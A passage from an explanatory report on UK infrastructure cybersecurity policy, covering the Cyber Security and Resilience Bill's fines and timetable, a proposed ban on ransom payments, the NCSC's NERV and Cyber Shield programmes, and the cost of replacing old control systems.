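Incident reports could help other operators prevent later attacks, though they will not stop the first one. They would also make the NCSC's forecast easier to check. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI-related incidents happen and prevent repeats. The details would be set after consultation with industry.

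**Penalties.** The maximum fine for a serious breach would rise from £17 million to the higher of £17 million and 4% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The UK's Cyber Security Resilience Bill at a glance*. The 4% figure exceeds £17 million only for companies with a turnover above £425 million. For some violations the limit is 10%, according to Mondaq's *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced into Parliament*. This higher limit applies to companies that defy a government direction on national security.

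Fines alone would rarely justify replacing old equipment. A company with a turnover of £1 billion could face a fine of up to £40 million. If it puts the chance of paying that at 5%, the expected cost is £2 million, far less than a £60 million replacement programme. An order to act would be more effective, because the company could not treat it as just another financial risk.

**Status and timing.** The Bill reached the Lords in June 2026, and peers defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and for a register of foreign powers that pose a cyber threat. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill returns to the Lords on 7 December. It could become law soon afterwards, but Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that many of its reforms need further regulations before they take effect. Consultation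 and drafting could easily take most of 2027. The government is still considering additions. In August, Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (2026) reported that one was a possible ban on buying from risky vendors.

Energy and water companies have had a legal duty to manage their cyber risks since 2018, and much of their old equipment is still running. Regulators can therefore ask why a controller is reachable from the internet without waiting for the Bill. They need enough inspectors who understand industrial systems, and the Lords committee asked ministers to ensure that regulators have the resources to enforce the rules. Companies would pay some of the cost of enforcement, because the Bill includes a clause on "powers to impose charges" (UK Parliament, *Explanatory Notes*, 2025).

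### A ban on ransom payments

The government also wants to make attacks on infrastructure less profitable. Central government departments are already banned from paying ransoms. In July 2025 the Home Office said it would extend the ban to the whole public sector, including councils, schools and the NHS, and to operators of critical national infrastructure. Nearly three-quarters of consultation respondents agreed. The extension is still a proposal, and it was not in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as introduced.

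A ban on ransom payments should lead gangs to look for victims outside Britain if they know that British operators cannot pay, but how well this works depends on what an attack costs them. Suppose 30% of operators would pay a £1 million ransom, so a gang expects £300,000 per victim. If a ban cuts that share to 3%, because a few still pay secretly, the gang expects £30,000, and an attack that costs £50,000 is no longer worthwhile. But if AI reduces the cost to £10,000, the attack is profitable again. The cheaper AI makes attacks, the more strictly the government would have to enforce the ban to get the same deterrent.

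Opponents of a payment ban worry most about an operator that has lost its backups and cannot restore an essential service without the attackers' decryption key. A ban could then prolong a water or hospital outage to deter attacks on others. Such cases may be rare, because paying does not reliably bring quick recovery, but ministers would face great pressure to make an exception, and gangs would notice if they did.

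The ban would not fix legacy control systems or deter hacktivists and hostile states that want disruption. The NCSC's forecast could also come true without anyone paying a ransom, so even a strict ban would make it less likely only if gangs stopped attacking operators, including those they now reach by accident.

### The new vulnerability centre and Cyber Shield

The Budget also provided £154 million for cyber defence, most of it for two NCSC programmes. The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre gets £70 million to use AI to find weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy. Cyber Shield gets £60 million for its first phase. If the £14.7 billion estimate of annual losses is roughly right, preventing 0.9% of one year's losses would cover the two programmes' combined £130 million.

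The NCSC already scans internet-connected devices in Britain and warns the owners of vulnerable ones. The Budget does not explain what NERV will do differently, and an NCSC spokesperson declined to tell Martin. Better scanning could be the quickest way for the state to help secure old control systems. The French refrigeration controllers were visible to anyone on the internet, so a scanner could have found them and someone could have phoned their owners. NERV could do this in Britain within months of opening.

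The NCSC cannot make the owner of a vulnerable machine act. It could report unfixed weaknesses to regulators, who can compel owners to act, but operators might then be less willing to let the agency look inside their networks. A reasonable compromise would be to give the owner a fixed period to disconnect or protect the machine, and tell the regulator only if the owner did neither. That would work best for weaknesses visible from outside, which the NCSC can find without the owner's cooperation.

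Cyber Shield is meant to deal with attacks as they happen. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes it as a programme for "agentic detection, analysis and response". Martin reports that the agency will provide a platform and threat intelligence, while security companies and open-source developers build AI agents that work inside organisations. In the government's early description, the agents would also find and fix weaknesses, but the first phase will focus on detecting and blocking attacks.

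An agent could protect an old controller without changing it, by stopping intruders in the office network before they reach it. This would be most valuable to small operators with nobody on duty at night. The £60 million pays for a first phase, and the programme has published no date by which infrastructure operators will have working agents, so it is a doubtful basis for any operator's plans for 2028.

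### Who would pay for replacement

Neither NERV nor Cyber Shield pays for new controllers. Taxpayers would have to provide most of the money for NHS trusts and other public bodies. Private water and energy networks get most of their money from customers, and economic regulators limit what they can charge. The current limits for water companies in England and Wales run to 2030. When Horne asks these companies to invest, he is therefore partly asking regulators to let bills rise, or shareholders to accept lower returns.

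The cost per household may be modest. Suppose a water company has old controllers at 300 remote sites, and replacing them costs £200,000 per site, or £60 million in total. Spread over a million households and ten years, that is £6 per household per year, before interest. Shareholders should arguably pay some of it, since customers may already have paid for maintenance that the company put off.

The company is limited more by time than by money. If its engineers could convert 50 sites a year from January 2027, they would finish 100 by the end of 2028 and the last in 2032. The other 200 would need barriers and monitoring until they were converted, so the company should first disconnect any controller that outsiders can reach and start the replacements at sites where it can't disconnect them.
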